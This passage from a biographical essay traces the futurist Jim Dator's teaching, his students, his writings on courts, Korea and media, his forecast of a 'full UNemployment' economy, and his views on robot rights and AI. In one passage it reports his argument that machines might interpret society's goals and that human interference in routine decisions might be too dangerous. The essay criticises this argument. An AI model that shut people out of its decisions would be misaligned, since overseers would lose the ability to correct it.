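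Dator also wanted the results to be strange. One of his "laws" holds that any useful statement about the future should appear ridiculous. When the governor of Hawaii asked people to save gasoline in 1973 by driving only to work, Dator answered that driving to work was the one thing he should have forbidden. People could work at home or nearby and save their gas for trips to the beach. When he retold the story twenty years later, he could support his argument with successful experiments in telework. In *The Living Embodiment of Futures Studies*, Jake Dunagan (2013) recalls watching a justice of the California Supreme Court object that courts short of money could hardly pay for a project described as ridiculous, but Dator refused to choose another word.

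### A government for Mars

For another of his assignments, students designed a government for Mars. According to Bell, Dator chose Mars because nobody has ever governed it. Students who redesign an existing state tend to keep most of what they know, whereas on Mars they have to justify every institution. He hoped that some of the results would be useful on Earth.

He also gave students in his political design courses a list of six faults he found in all existing governments, and asked them to design systems that would overcome them. Governments are undemocratic, because they favor some groups and shut out others. They neglect future generations. They are "murderous", because they treat killing as a legitimate use of power. They put officials' convenience before the public's needs, they favor the nation over both smaller and larger communities, and they privilege men. The point about killing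 came from Glenn Paige, a Hawaii colleague who had defended the Korean War in a well-known book and later publicly recanted. Dator wrote that nobody had influenced him more than Paige.

Some of these aims conflict. For example, a government that protects people not yet born must sometimes overrule living voters, and someone must decide when. These conflicts make it a good assignment, because students cannot simply fix one fault after another.

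It reflects Dator's belief that institutions shape behavior more than good intentions do. Sweeney learned this in the last class of one course, when he gave a long theoretical speech against the assumptions of the whole exercise. After an awkward silence, Dator said, "But John, structure matters." In Dator's view, people invented their institutions and can invent better ones, but they have to do it from inside the old ones, which are rigged against change. Mars removes the need to work from inside old institutions, which on Earth may be harder than inventing better ones.

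### Students and critics

Several of Dator's students became well known in the field. Inayatullah became a professor of futures studies in Taiwan and Australia and built the four futures into his own method. Schultz, who wrote her 1995 dissertation on "futures fluency", works as a consultant in Britain. Jones taught political science and public policy, and was the federation's secretary-general from 2001 to 2005. Dunagan joined the Institute for the Future, a research group in California. He had come to Hawaii because of a manuscript on quantum physics and politics that someone had left at his used bookstore in Alabama. Stuart Candy, who worked in the same office at the center, became known for staging scenarios that people can walk into.

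The London-based scholar Ziauddin Sardar told Serra that Dator was a somewhat tragic figure, because none of his students except perhaps Inayatullah had reached a comparable position. Serra wrote that the remark hurt, but he thought Sardar had a point. He still concluded that Dator had prepared him well by teaching him the principles and leaving him to find his own methods.

Other critics complained that Dator had turned out an army of clones. Jones replied that there was no cult of personality, only a "cult of alternative futures thinking", and said that in the early years his own group had burned Dator in effigy at a monthly meeting to celebrate their intellectual independence. The students' dissertations are better evidence of that independence than the effigy. Dator was skeptical of religion and enthusiastic about technology, yet he supported Inayatullah's dissertation on an Indian spiritual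 thinker and Jones's on Gaia, the idea that the Earth behaves like a living organism. Still, Jones and Dunagan each admit, in nearly the same words, to asking themselves what Dator would do. His students seem to have adopted his manner and his insistence on multiple futures much more than his opinions.

He had less success with his own department. Most of its members "did not get" futures studies, according to Jones, though they grudgingly respected him and relied on him to settle their quarrels. This affected recruitment, and Debora Halbert, a former research assistant who had returned to Hawaii as a professor, wrote in *Serendipitous Connections and the Future of Futures Studies* (2013) that the program had to reject good applicants because they did not fit into political science.

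Halbert was more worried about the center, where she said Dator "plays all the roles". He had raised most of its money and been its scholarly voice for over forty years. She wanted a full-time director, an endowed chair and eventually an independent degree, and admitted that this would cost millions of dollars.

Dunagan's essay unintentionally supports Halbert. In December 2005, about 25 students, alumni and friends met without Dator to imagine the center's future, and agreed that it should become "the living embodiment of futures studies". Dunagan later realized that they had described Dator. The center continued under a colleague from the same department after Dator's time as director, but it still had no full-time director a decade after Halbert's warning.

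## Publications, honors and work after retirement

Dator kept writing and lecturing after he left the center. His publications show what he thought at a given time more directly than anyone's memories do. The Hawaii Research Center for Futures Studies keeps an archive of his papers, sorted by subject, most with a year. The archive has gaps (the section on Japan contains nothing from the 1960s), but it shows roughly how his interests changed.

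Twelve of the twenty papers on courts date from 1987 to 1994, when state court systems were starting to study their own futures. Inayatullah writes that thirty-two states eventually set up commissions to do so. Dator wrote about courts less often after 1994, but his later work includes a 2012 chapter on communication technology and the law. His writing on East Asia shifted from Japan to Korea. Four of the five papers on Japan are from 1990 to 1992, while the dated English papers on Korea are all from 2004 to 2009. This is probably partly because Korean agencies were hiring the center in those years.

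By Inayatullah's account, Dator's 1975 essay "De-Colonizing the Future" argued that developing countries should stop following the West's model and leap past it to a good society of their own design. This position was radical at the time. It also complicates the idea that Dator moved steadily from one path of progress to many. He was already defending separate paths in 1975, yet in the title of his 1992 paper on Japan he again put two countries on a single path.

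Inayatullah cites African communities that went straight to digital technology, without ever having landlines, as practical evidence for Dator's 1975 argument. But these communities skipped a stage of Western development and still ended up with much the same phones as everyone else, whereas Dator had asked for a different outcome from the West's.

In a 2004 paper, Dator described South Korea as an emerging "dream society", in which images and aesthetic experience matter more than information. Korea was then exporting its television dramas and pop music across Asia. According to Inayatullah, the global financial crisis later gave Korean leaders another reason to want more than to catch up with the West, because the West had failed to see the crisis coming.

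### Media, space and the end of growth

Much of Dator's work on media starts from McLuhan's line about people and their tools. *Mutative Media* (2014), which he wrote with John Sweeney and Aubrey Yee, examines how communication technologies affect who holds power. He explained the word "mutative" in a talk in Morocco two years later. Dator (2016) described technology in *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* as neither good nor bad, but never neutral, because it always changes the people who use it. The first part of this description is close to a well-known "law" of the historian Melvin Kranzberg.

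Dator defines technology broadly. He counts "orgware", the organization that goes with hardware and software, as part of it, so a court or a parliament is partly a technology too. Attributing change to technology therefore need not conflict with what he told Sweeney in class, that structure matters.

Dator published two other books in 2012 on subjects he had taught. *Social Foundations of Human Space Exploration* is about the social side of sending people into space. He also edited *Nonkilling Futures* for the Center for Global Nonkilling, which his colleague Glenn Paige had founded.

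In the 2000s he also became more worried about energy, and in 2005 he warned that Hawaii had to prepare for a decline in oil. World production kept rising for most of the following years, so the warning was early, if not wrong. His concern soon widened from oil to economic growth. Flux Hawaii's *The Man of Futures*, a profile from his eighties, quotes him as saying that "one way of life is coming to a crashing halt". He said that for 200 years everyone had known the future was continued growth, but he thought the forces behind that growth had ended. He was fairly cheerful about this because he saw an ending as a chance for people to begin something new.

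This is hard to reconcile with his teaching that none of the four generic futures is more likely than another. If the forces behind growth have ended, continued growth is less likely than the other three. Dator could answer that he was criticizing the official image of the future, not estimating how likely it was. But he said both things in the profile, and a client who heard them would reasonably conclude that he no longer considered the four equally likely.

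### Posts and honors

The dates of Dator's outside posts are hard to establish because the main sources are biographical notes that don't give starting years. IRES's *Jim Dator* (2016), a note from the Moroccan institute that hosted his talk, already describes him as a former director of the Hawaii center. It lists him as co-chair and core lecturer in space humanities at the International Space University in Strasbourg, and as adjunct professor at the Graduate School of Futures Strategy of KAIST, a science and technology university in Daejeon, Korea. It also lists him as editor-in-chief of the journal *World Futures Review*. The publisher's note for his 2019 collection lists the same three posts, so he probably held them from at least 2016 to 2019.

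The Strasbourg and KAIST posts may be somewhat older. SOIF's *Jim Dator*, a profile from the School of International Futures, lists both, and the newest work it lists is from 2015. The profile does not mention the journal, which suggests that Dator became editor at about that time, though the profile may have been out of date. His connection with the school included a 2014 presentation on foresight in government.

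The profile also lists Danforth, Woodrow Wilson and Fulbright fellowships, again without years. It reads like a shortened CV, so Dator himself was probably the source for these honors, though that is no reason to doubt them. The Danforth and Woodrow Wilson programs mostly supported graduate students who planned to teach in colleges, so both awards probably date from the 1950s. The Fulbright could date from almost any part of his career, since that program pays for both study and teaching abroad.

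According to the profile, he was also a fellow of the World Academy of Art and Science, an international society of scholars, and had sat on its executive council. His best-documented honor is the 2013 festschrift, because its contributors signed what they wrote.

### Work without jobs

By 2016 Dator was a professor emeritus. He worked with the US Forest Service, using the four futures to explore what might become of nanocellulose, a material of very fine wood fibers that can strengthen other products. In 2019 he published *A Noticer in Time*, a collection of his papers. Its 39 chapters, written between 1967 and 2018, cover subjects from food and families to energy and future generations, though a few early pieces on politics and religion have little to do with the future. Michael Conlin, a tourism scholar, called the book a "must have" for anyone in his field. Dator returned to the dream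 society in two later books, *Beyond Identities* (2022) and *Living Make-Belief* (2024).

His main public theme in these years was the end of paid work. In a January 2016 interview with Hawaii Public Radio, he described a future in which only five to ten percent of people would need jobs. Tanigawa (2016), who interviewed him, reported that he thought the change was already half complete. American unemployment was only about 5 percent at the time, so he cannot have meant that half the jobs had gone. He may have meant that the technology was half developed, but that is very difficult to measure.

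He made the full argument in Morocco that July. Machines, he said, had taken over much physical labor and were now taking over decisions, which they could make faster, more fairly and more patiently than people. Unless people chose otherwise or society collapsed, the world would soon need little human labor. Full employment would then be impossible, and governments should aim for "full UNemployment" instead. That meant reinventing the economy so that people could live without wages, and changing schools to teach children to live contentedly without work. Dator believed that hunters and gatherers had lived this way, amid plenty and with little effort, until farming and industry forced most people to work increasingly hard. Many anthropologists would consider that account too favorable.

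Humans would still have one important job, setting society's basic goals. Yet Dator added that machines might work out what those goals meant in practice, and that it might be too dangerous to let "selfish, lazy, error-prone humans" interfere with routine decisions. This argument has a gap, because people who find that the machines have misunderstood a goal need some way to step in, and Dator had just given reasons for keeping them out.

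He warned that the same technology could also support a disciplined society of total surveillance, and he asked who would do the monitoring and for what ends. The question applies equally to his hopeful version, because somebody would have to choose the goals there too.

### Robots and artificial intelligence

Dator had long been hopeful about intelligent machines. Inayatullah, who took his introductory course in 1976, remembers him praising artificial intelligence, space travel and genetic engineering when students on campus were drawn to green politics and a simpler, more spiritual life. Inayatullah recalled this 37 years later, but it fits Dator's habit of disagreeing with whatever his audience took for granted.

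The subject then moved to the Hawaii courts, where Dator, the interns and senior officials regularly discussed whether robots might one day have rights. Two members of the courts' research program, McNally and Inayatullah, turned the question into a paper, *The rights of robots* (1988). Dator was not an author, though he had persuaded the courts to start the program. McNally and Inayatullah argued that rights are legal conventions, not facts of nature. Slaves, women and children had all once lacked rights that later seemed obvious, and extending them to each group had been nearly unthinkable beforehand.

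McNally and Inayatullah took their test for legal rights from the legal scholar Christopher Stone, who had asked whether trees could have rights. Under this test, a thing has rights if it can bring a case, the court considers the injury to the thing itself, and the remedy benefits it. A beaten slave has no rights in a case where the owner collects the damages. They thought courts would most likely treat robots as slaves at first, but saw a strong possibility that robots would have rights within 25 to 50 years, between 2013 and 2038. Some of their technical forecasts were much too early, such as computers made from living material by the early 1990s. Their main argument does not depend on these forecasts, because if rights are conventions, a legislature could grant or refuse them however intelligent the machine is.

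Inayatullah's paper on robot rights was mocked more than any of his other work. In *The Rights of Your Robots*, Inayatullah (1998) recalled that Pakistani colleagues asked why he worried about robots when his own colleagues had no human rights. He defended the paper by citing Dator's law that useful statements about the future should appear ridiculous. The law is a weaker defense than he hoped, because many ridiculous statements are useless.

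Dator raised the same questions himself in "Selling Chips to Robots" (1990) and "On the Rights and Rites of Humans and Artilects" (2008), whose title uses a word for artificial intellects that puts them on a level with humans. In his 1993 keynote at Turku, *Dogs don't bark at parked cars*, he said that people would soon be struggling with the legal rights of robots and with "whether you should allow your son to marry one". Elon University classified the passage as a prediction, a label he would presumably have rejected.

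He was less definite about what people and intelligent machines owe each other. In the 2016 talk, nearly all the duties fall on the machines, which do the work while people set the goals, play and pray. He mentioned no human duty toward machines. But he ended with a Richard Brautigan poem in which mammals and computers live together "in mutually programming harmony", a more equal arrangement than the one he had described.

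Dator moved further in this direction at about 91, in an essay for *Being Human in 2035* (2025). The collection contains experts' answers to a question from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center about how AI would change human life over the next ten years. In his answer, published in the center's *Essays Part III*, he wrote that AI was "rapidly becoming its own mode of consciousness and decision-making" and that people should embrace it instead of ignoring or fearing it. He had treated machines mainly as workers in 2016, but now he described human and artificial intelligence as two passing steps in a long evolution. He thought that research on how cells and plants solve problems might make both look unimportant.

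He said little about the ten years in question, as was usual for him. In *Futures of Identity, Racism, and Diversity*, Dator (2004) had defined "the futures" as twenty to fifty years away and excluded the next decade. He was also bored by much of the current debate about AI, which he thought repeated old fears and enthusiasms as if the field had begun with ChatGPT.

Dator wrote in the essay that there is no "better" or "worse" in evolution, including the kind that people bring about through technology. This claim is difficult to reconcile with the rest of his work, because he had spent half a century asking people to decide which future they would prefer, and they cannot do that without calling some futures better than others. He may have meant only that preferences belong to people and not to evolution, and he certainly had preferences of his own. He ended the essay by warning that the world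 might be turning into a dream society after all, one of "performance, schtick and make-believe", and that with authoritarianism rising everywhere, AI might never have a chance against human fantasies.
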